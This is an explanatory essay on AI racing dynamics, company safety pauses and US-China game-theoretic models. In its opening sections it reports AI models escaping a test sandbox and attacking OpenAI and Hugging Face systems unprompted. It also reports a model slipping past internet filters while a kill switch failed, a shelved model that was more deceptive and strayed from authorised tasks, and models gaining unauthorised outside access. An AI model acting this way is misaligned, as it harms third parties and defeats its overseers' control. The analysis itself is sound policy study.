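In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. After breaking out, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

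Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives this incident as one of two reasons to slow down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He urges every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

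Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many other jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

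The company also expanded its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that automated tools would alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that staff would have to pause the run if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, which is a lot for a company short of computing power and more than a symbolic gesture would need.

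OpenAI's own rules partly explain the pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, so continuing as before would have risked breaking a rule it had written more than a year earlier. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI and dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after Axios first reported the delay.

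The new precautions soon failed. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters meant to block its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed too. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

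OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a short delay, because OpenAI gave up a product it had already paid to train. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November limited the commercial damage.

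To limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The weights are now public, so anyone can download and run the model, and Moonshot can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it. That makes precautions during training especially important. But people who download the weights can also train the model further, and a model that scores 81% is still a capable tool for attackers.

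By late November, the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were holding back models stronger than those they had released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

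OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Delaying a release reduces misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the developer can still use the model in its own research.

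### Caution, reputation or rivalry?

These decisions show that competition doesn't force developers to release everything as soon as they can, but their reasons for holding back are much harder to establish.

A cautious developer would respond to its own test results, whatever its competitors did. One that cared most about its reputation would favour measures that outsiders can see. One that feared lawsuits would concentrate on harm to identifiable victims who could sue, such as Hugging Face, and worry less about a small risk to everyone. OpenAI's slowdown in August fits all three motives. It followed a worrying assessment of Astra, OpenAI gave the news to Axios first, and many of the new measures dealt with break-ins.

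OpenAI also had other reasons to pause. Several senior people had recently left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom and who considered the effort legitimate. He thought even more researchers would have left without a pause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have frightened investors.

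OpenAI said that the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. But its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the breach and Astra's abilities as the two developments that had made the work more urgent. The breach may have mattered most because it changed people's estimates of the danger.

Such restraint would fit *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which developers that care only about profit slow down once they think the hazard is high enough. It therefore doesn't prove that a developer has put the public first or that the multipolar trap is gone.

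OpenAI also gave up fairly little by pausing. In Gan's scenario, a month's delay reduces a racing developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so by that measure they would have reduced its expected payoff by a little over 2% even if they had stopped all its work, which they didn't. A selfish developer might well accept that loss to avoid a scandal. A year's delay would be much stronger evidence about its motives.

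In August, OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar competition for customers, staff and investors, but only OpenAI decided to pause some of its work. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Market pressure alone can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had suffered a worse incident and had a more worrying model, although Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

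This episode fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top, because OpenAI paused and its closest competitor, Anthropic, didn't follow. Anthropic called for a slower pace a month later, so OpenAI's example may have had a delayed effect, but Amodei attributes the call to the incident and the speed of progress.

The effect of competition is easiest to see in the safety policies, because the companies themselves cite it. But a developer that wants fewer restrictions has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. Anthropic also had reasons for changing its policy that had little to do with competition. It had found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that ruling out dangerous research abilities was becoming harder and more subjective.

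Public evidence is skewed in both directions. Companies usually announce their pauses but say little about tests they cut short, while journalists hear more from worried employees than from contented ones. It would be fairer to compare how long a developer tests its models in the weeks after a competitor's launch with how long it tests them at other times, but outsiders rarely have the necessary dates.

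### Do customers pay for safety?

Competition can improve safety when customers want it and can recognise it. Parents pay more for safer baby products, and carmakers advertise their crash-test results. Similarly, a business that buys an AI agent doesn't want it to delete files, leak secrets or attack another company. In Tsoy's model, competition tends to improve this everyday kind of safety.

People don't always buy safety even for themselves, though. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2% of buyers chose them. Safety that protects strangers is harder to sell. If a model raises the risk of a global catastrophe, a customer who chooses a safer one is in the same position as the fish farmer, paying the full extra price for a tiny share of the benefit.

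Demand for Astra suggests that a warning does little to deter buyers. Ten days after OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use had left the company short of computing power and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Some customers may have trusted the new safeguards despite the rating. The shortage also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to welcome a slower pace while Altman was discussing a possible joint pause with rivals.

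Anthropic's success fits Amodei's theory better. The company built its reputation on caution and, according to the critic Dave Karpf, was winning the race by September 2026. This shows that a company can be known for safety and succeed commercially, but not that customers chose Anthropic for its safety, since they may have preferred its models.

Employees may influence companies more than customers do, since they see the tests and can threaten to leave. But if the most worried researchers resign, those who remain are on average less worried and will resist less when an executive next wants to hurry.

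### Companies as their own judges

Executives make the crucial decisions under both companies' policies. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders recommends what to do with a risky model, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the assessment relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve.

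Anthropic also defines the threshold that triggers its strictest commitments. In July 2026 it revised the threshold for automated research. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, as long as overall progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic reasoned that other factors might keep offsetting the tools' effect. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic itself judges whether that crosses the threshold, even though a finding that it does could oblige the company to delay its own models.

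The policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic and lets them publish their criticisms. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version omitted something important. But the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one.

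Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but doubts that his sincerity will survive commercial pressure. Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and that Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. The second point is less damaging than it sounds, because a race to the top also involves getting competitors to copy good practices. But those practices may not be the ones the public needs most, only the ones Anthropic finds easiest.

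Karpf mainly objects to embedded evaluators who are there only at the developer's invitation. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Evaluators who depend on the industry for money or future jobs may hesitate to criticise it, and those paid much less than its staff may be no match for them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that they are backed by heavy fines.

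## Are the United States and China in the same kind of race?

Bank supervisors get their power from a government, but nobody has that kind of power over both the United States and China. If one broke a promise to slow down, the other could protest, retaliate or speed up too, but no court could make either stop. The common speed limit that lowers the risk so much in Gan's model would need the continuing consent of both governments.

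The stakes are also higher, because a company that finishes second loses customers, while a state may fear for its survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, for example by cyberattack, but the rival would keep a working nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down its missiles, and then dictate terms.

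A government that fears a rival's strategic monopoly may accept enormous risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of losing control above 10%, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the 2013 race model, that slogan corresponds to an enmity above 1, which means that a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

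Inspection is harder between states. A developer can invite an outside evaluator into its offices, but an army has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its most useful systems. Satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what runs inside it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, long delays in noticing that a rival has started racing can turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. Military secrecy makes such delays likely.

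States can also sabotage each other. A company that hacked a competitor's training run would face prosecution, whereas governments routinely hack each other and deny it. Sabotage makes the rivalry more dangerous, but it also gives each state a way to stop the other that companies don't have.

In both countries, however, private companies build much of the frontier AI, and governments have their own internal contests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that an American president also competes for re-election, which can reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. Models of the race between states mostly leave this out and treat each country as one player.

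### Why states might start before it is safe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* asks when a state would deploy AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe if deployed now, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and I the cost of building the system. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first (the leader) can expect

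πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the follower can expect

−(1 − π)D.

Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, D is 500 and I is 10. The leader then expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −100. Both lose on average, but the leader loses less, since the expected cost of catastrophe, 100, is the same for both and cancels out. The leader does better than the follower whenever V is above I/π, but its own payoff is positive only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The paper calls the range in between the "suicide region":

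I/π < V < (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5. If a catastrophe cost each state 1,000 instead of 500, the upper end would rise to 262.5 and the lower end would stay where it was. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. (The paper also prints a condition for followers that get a share of the prize, but that condition doesn't follow from its payoffs.)

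The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike survives as long as its rival doesn't launch one either, so the fear of retaliation holds both back. But a rival's AGI could still ruin a state that doesn't deploy its own.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, because the paper studies a race already under way. If waiting by both is worth 0, and two states that both try to deploy are equally likely to be first, the example becomes:

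| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| **A deploys** | −30, −100 | −65, −65 |

This is a stag hunt, so A should wait if it thinks B is more than about 54% likely to wait. The game remains a stag hunt throughout the suicide region, because the region's upper end is the point where deploying becomes the better choice even if the rival waits. Two states inside the region are trapped by mistrust, and they can escape without any change in the payoffs.

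The two states would also gain by leaving the race. In the model, safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk each year. If it took three years to reach a π of 80%, three more years would bring it to 96%. The leader could then expect a payoff of 66 and the follower −20, so two evenly matched states would gain 23 each on average instead of losing 65.

### The saviour's trap

So far, both states are equally careful. Now suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 80% and its rival's with a probability of only 70%. The advantage of going first becomes

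π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, which the paper calls the "saviour premium", is 500 × 0.1 = 50 in the example. It is large enough that a state would rather deploy a worthless AGI, with an expected loss of 110, than let its rival deploy first, with an expected loss of 150. The danger no longer cancels out, and the states that fear a catastrophe most now have the strongest reason to hurry. Each state can believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, although at most one of them can be right.

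Even so, a state that was sure its rival would wait would not need to race to protect the world from that rival. When V is 100, waiting is still the best reply to a rival that waits, but the confidence a state needs that its rival will wait rises from 54% to 67%.

The argument also depends on the winner being able to stop the loser. If the United States deployed first and China then deployed its own system, the world would face both the 20% risk from the American system and the 30% risk from the Chinese one. If the two risks were independent, the combined risk would be 44%. The model excludes this case by ending the game at the first deployment.

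American officials reason similarly. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American AI developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was talking about attacks rather than a loss of control, but he too treated a more dangerous rival as a reason to stay ahead.

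The paper proposes two remedies, both harder to apply to states than to companies. One is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, or 1,000 in the example, to make the leader as careful as someone who counted both states' losses. A court could hold such a deposit from a company, but none could collect it from a superpower. The paper also concedes that no country could afford 2D if the danger were global ruin.

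The other remedy is to share the AGI's value. In the example, neither state would have a reason to rush if the follower were sure of getting about 44% of it. But nobody could force a state with absolute superiority to keep its promise to share.

Monitoring helps early in the race, because a leader that sees its rival is years from deployment knows it has time to be careful. Near the end it may do harm, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may gamble on launching an unsafe system first, much as laggards do in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

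### When would a moratorium serve both states?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful, mainly because it lets each state choose between racing and pausing and counts the outcome in which both pause. If both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how much luck matters. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a further 0.15 in capability. In return, it accepts a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary a great deal.

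A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, which plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 race model and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. But C can be far larger than the value of winning, so a state can fear a catastrophe much more than defeat.

Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time. If C is 4, meaning that a catastrophe is four times as far below defeat as victory is above it, the payoffs are:

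| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

A moratorium now serves each state's own interest, provided it thinks the chance that the other will also pause is above about 31%. More generally, a state prefers to pause with a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1,

where p is its own chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.6. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for other cases:

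| Case | Pauses with a pausing rival if C is at least | Pauses even if the rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A moratorium becomes easier if winning matters less or luck matters more. If one side has a clear lead of 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 that a laggard gains by racing, the leader can pause and probably still win. But the laggard would very likely lose a slow and careful race, so it has to fear catastrophe much more before it agrees to pause. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "subversion".

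When both states pause in the model, one of them still eventually wins safely and collects the prize, whereas a real moratorium would leave both without superintelligence for as long as it lasted. If two equal states valued that outcome at 0.3 instead of 0.5, C would have to be at least 3.2, twice the original threshold. The laggard, however, might prefer a moratorium to a slow race it expects to lose.

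The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and these estimates can also fall. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the paper's main examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

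### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify that they had stopped developing them. They also reject a national crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China could detect such a project by satellite and would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the superintelligence.

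They expect deterrence instead. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance would disable the project before it succeeded, and since every state knows this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The attacks could escalate in stages:

- spying on a developer's staff and messages
- secretly corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
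- openly hacking a data centre or its power supply
- bombing the data centre
- attacking or threatening targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this deterrence already exists, because AI projects are vulnerable to spying and attack. A single unknown flaw in a messaging app could let a foreign agency read a developer's plans. Burying a data centre to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still reach it. To keep the balance stable, they recommend making the stages of escalation clear in advance, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

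Sabotage would supply the retaliation that is missing from the "suicide region". Suppose V is 200 in the earlier example. Deploying first is then worth 50 even if the rival waits, so trust alone can't prevent it. If a sabotaged country loses only its investment of 10, the rival needs more than an 83% chance of success to deter deployment. If the rival also inflicts punishment worth 100 whenever it stops the project, a chance of about 31% is enough. Deterrence may therefore depend on punishment at least as much as on sabotage, and harsh punishment between nuclear powers could start a war.

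A bid for AI dominance may also have no obvious beginning, whereas everybody can recognise a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs without humans. AI could take over the research a few tasks at a time, and no single month's progress would seem to justify a war. A state might wait too long for certainty, or act early and bomb a data centre that was serving ordinary customers.

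Covert sabotage is attractive because corrupted training data can pass for an ordinary bug. But if the victim never learns that anyone attacked it, the attack delays one project without deterring the next. A known attack deters better but is more likely to provoke a response. The effects of sabotage may not last, either. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A developer with copies of its model and code could start again elsewhere. Tampering might also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent if it damaged a powerful system's safeguards without stopping the system.

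The proposal's best feature is that each state can act without the other's consent. The proposal also has more in common with a moratorium than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. If inspectors could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one well enough to justify an attack, they could also check whether a state was keeping to an agreed limit. The threat of sabotage could then help enforce that limit.

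The claim that such deterrence already works is hard to test. American developers have continued to train stronger models since 2025, which could mean that no rival has yet seen a bid for dominance, or that no developer takes the threat seriously.

### What the two governments have done

The best Chinese open-weight models trail the strongest American models by months, and distillation may have helped narrow the gap. The gap's true size is uncertain because the leading American developers are holding back models stronger than the ones they sell.

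The United States tries to preserve its lead by limiting the chips China can buy. In November 2026, Bessent said Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He also said there was a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. He has a political interest in saying that the controls work. But if orders are as few as he says, the licences give Washington less leverage, because it can't pressure China by threatening to withhold chips that China doesn't buy.

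In the moratorium model, a longer American lead would make a pause easier for the United States to accept and harder for China. The US government doesn't seem to want to use its lead to pause. Trump said when he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

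Two beliefs could explain this. Trump may think that losing control of AI would do little harm. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control. Or Trump may expect China to race whatever the United States does, and a leader who expects that may keep racing even if he fears catastrophe. Better evidence about the danger might change the first belief, but changing the second would require evidence about China.

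The two governments have nevertheless started to talk about AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By July, officials were planning talks for September, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first on AI under the Trump administration. Negotiators then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

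During the visit, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, hold further talks by November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the agreed steps could keep problems from escalating.

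An incident channel could help after an accident like the Hugging Face breach. If American models broke into a Chinese power company's systems without instructions, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it wasn't under attack. That matters even more if each side is prepared to answer a cyberattack with one of its own. But a warning would also reveal to a rival what the sender's models can do and how badly it controls them, so each government has a reason to keep quiet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as of mid-November, there was no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

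Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow down. Shared tests could still help indirectly. If both governments saw the same alarming result, each would know that the other had seen it, and their estimates of the danger might move closer together.

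At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent insisted that the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the two sides could agree, since neither falls behind in the race by keeping a human in charge of a major attack. The agreement also covers decisions made inside a military command, where inspection is hardest.

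So far, the two governments have agreed on measures that could prevent misunderstandings and accidents. None of these reduces the reward for finishing first, which drives the race in the "suicide region" model. The measures could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, but only if the governments use them.

### Is there a race at all?

Some scholars think the danger comes partly from describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and treat possible partners as enemies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that acting as if it were could start such a race.

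A company can use the story of a race with China to oppose regulation, a security agency to ask for money, and a politician to look tough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises the more dramatic versions of the story. It calls *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project in which rivalry with China can end in disaster, "speculative science fiction".

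The rivalry between the two countries is real, even if some of those who describe it have an interest in doing so. The same think tank pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Bessent speaks openly of competition for AI supremacy, and the United States restricts chip exports because of it.

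It is less clear whether both are racing towards superintelligence. A company may plan to build it without its government sharing that goal, and a government can want strong AI companies for the same reasons it wants strong carmakers. The small number of H200 orders from China is weak evidence that its government isn't in such a race. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a year or two would probably take every good chip it could get, even while building its own industry. But it might still refuse American chips for fear of hidden surveillance or a sudden ban, and the licensed orders don't include chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

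A false story can also produce a real race, as the imagined Soviet missile lead did. In the moratorium example with a C of 4, each state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 31% likely to pause. If American officials hear often enough that China will never stop, they may decide the chance is only 10% and race. China's leaders would then have good evidence that the United States won't stop, whatever they had intended before.

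## Why might AI built as many services ease the pressure?

In most models of an AI race, caution slows developers down and the winner gains a great deal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute between 2016 and 2018, Drexler gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. If his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is right, rivals have less to gain from carelessness and from winning, and they have better ways to check each other.

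### Intelligence without a single agent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made famous the danger of a single system that improves itself, makes plans and acts in the world to achieve its own goals. In CAIS, no single system has to be generally intelligent. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part, with limited time and resources. The collection is general because some services develop new ones. If a customer needs something no existing service can do, development services work out what the customer wants, then build and test a system that does it. Some of the resulting products can be agents, as long as their tasks have limits.

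Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes a text in one language, produces a version in another, and is finished. To do this superbly, it might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but this knowledge doesn't give it a goal beyond the next text. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something else, such as plotting to gain influence, lowers its score. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. Translation is a favourable example, though, because each job has a clear end, unlike running a company.

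Drexler also keeps the development of a system separate from its use. The translator doesn't contain the machinery that trained it and doesn't rewrite itself while in use, so developers can test the product that customers will get. They improve later versions centrally, using data from all the copies. When Drexler wrote, Tesla was already making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and pooling their data to train the software.

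The same separation changes how AI might speed up its own development. If AI can eventually speed up every task that people do, that includes the tasks that make up AI research. One tool might search for better network designs while another designs chips. Each would make the other's work faster, and neither would need to improve itself. Progress could be just as fast as with a self-improving machine, but people could inspect and test the parts. The speed matters in a race, because few developers would choose a safer approach that was much slower.

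When Drexler wrote the report, translation programs did little except translate. A large language model can now translate, write software and plan a project, so separate services no longer have to be separate systems. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides the work by role instead. If the task were to build a factory, some models would propose plans and others would criticise them. Other systems would carry out the chosen steps within a budget and a schedule, while others monitored the results and people guided the whole process. The same powerful model could fill every role, as long as the plans passed between roles were in a form that others could inspect.

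In a 2023 retrospective on the report, Drexler wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well. Although he was assessing his own work, a market with many AI products and research tools looks more like what he described than like a single machine improving itself in secret.

### Less to gain from cutting corners

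Drexler starts from the premise that customers and armies value an AI system for what it does for them, such as driving a car or disarming an opponent. He argues that a comprehensive set of services could do all of these things, so there is little practical reason to build a self-modifying agent, which would be harder to make and more dangerous. This challenges the common expectation that developers will build self-improving, general-purpose agents because such agents would be uniquely useful.

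Building AI as many services would change the prisoner's dilemma between two developers that can each be careful or fast. If "fast" means building a risky agent and "careful" means building services that work just as well, a developer gains no advantage by building the agent. All four outcomes would be worth about the same before counting accidents, so even a small extra danger from the agent would favour services. But developers could still race to release better services, and might skip tests to be first.

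Drexler answers part of that worry by arguing that human oversight need not slow basic research. His premise is that research on algorithms and training methods has no direct effect on the world, whereas applications do. He then separates the ways in which people can be involved:

- **Participation** means doing some of the work, which can hold it up.
- **Guidance** means setting aims and judging results.
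- **Monitoring** means watching for danger so that somebody can intervene.

Drexler concludes that basic research could run at full speed without giving up oversight, because people can guide and monitor the research while it runs. Applications need much more human involvement, but developers would do a lot of that work anyway, because they can't make a product people will use without finding out what people want.

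Suppose each round of automated research takes ten days and a human check takes two. Waiting for the check before starting the next round makes each round 20% longer. If AI later cuts a round to one day, waiting makes each round three times as long, and a developer in a close race would be tempted to skip the check. People could check the results while the research continues, but by the time they found a problem, two more rounds would have built on it. The premise that a model can't affect the world until somebody turns it into a product is also weaker than it looked in 2019, because the Hugging Face breach showed that it can.

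Competition might also push people to hand over decisions to AI. Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions, such as steering missiles or trading shares within fractions of a second, where a slow human loses. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader who chooses among them loses only the time it takes to choose. People can also approve fast responses in advance. For example, American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for a swift counterstrike. Drexler concludes that keeping people in charge of strategy brings little disadvantage, and that senior officials will keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

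The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in major military decisions fits this prediction, though neither side has yet had to honour it under pressure. Tactical and strategic decisions may also be hard to tell apart in a crisis, when a series of quick tactical responses can start a war that no strategist chose.

If these arguments hold, developers lose less speed by making their systems safe. Drexler's claim that unsafe development is mainly a problem of bad actors depends on this being true.

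### A smaller prize for winning

Bostrom's book describes "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, such as hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. Drexler points out that Bostrom defines these by comparison with everybody else, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards. A system that could break into every computer in use today would have a superpower now, but only a supercapability if equally able systems had already patched those computers. Superintelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee dominance, which also requires a large lead.

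Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how widely AI capability spreads. Drexler expects AI capability to come from many research groups using many tools, since the field already worked that way. Once a group has a powerful system, it can train and run more copies for other purposes, including checking the original. He concludes that any one system will face others of similar ability, and that the rest of the world will have more AI capability than that system does.

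Drexler doesn't think this spread is certain. If progress accelerated steeply and depended on private tools, one developer could get far ahead. CAIS is compatible with either outcome, because the research tasks would be much the same whether one organisation or fifty did them. He also mentions dividing complementary capabilities among organisations so that they depend on each other and can see more of each other's work. A developer that needed a rival's training tools would find it harder to advance quickly in secret.

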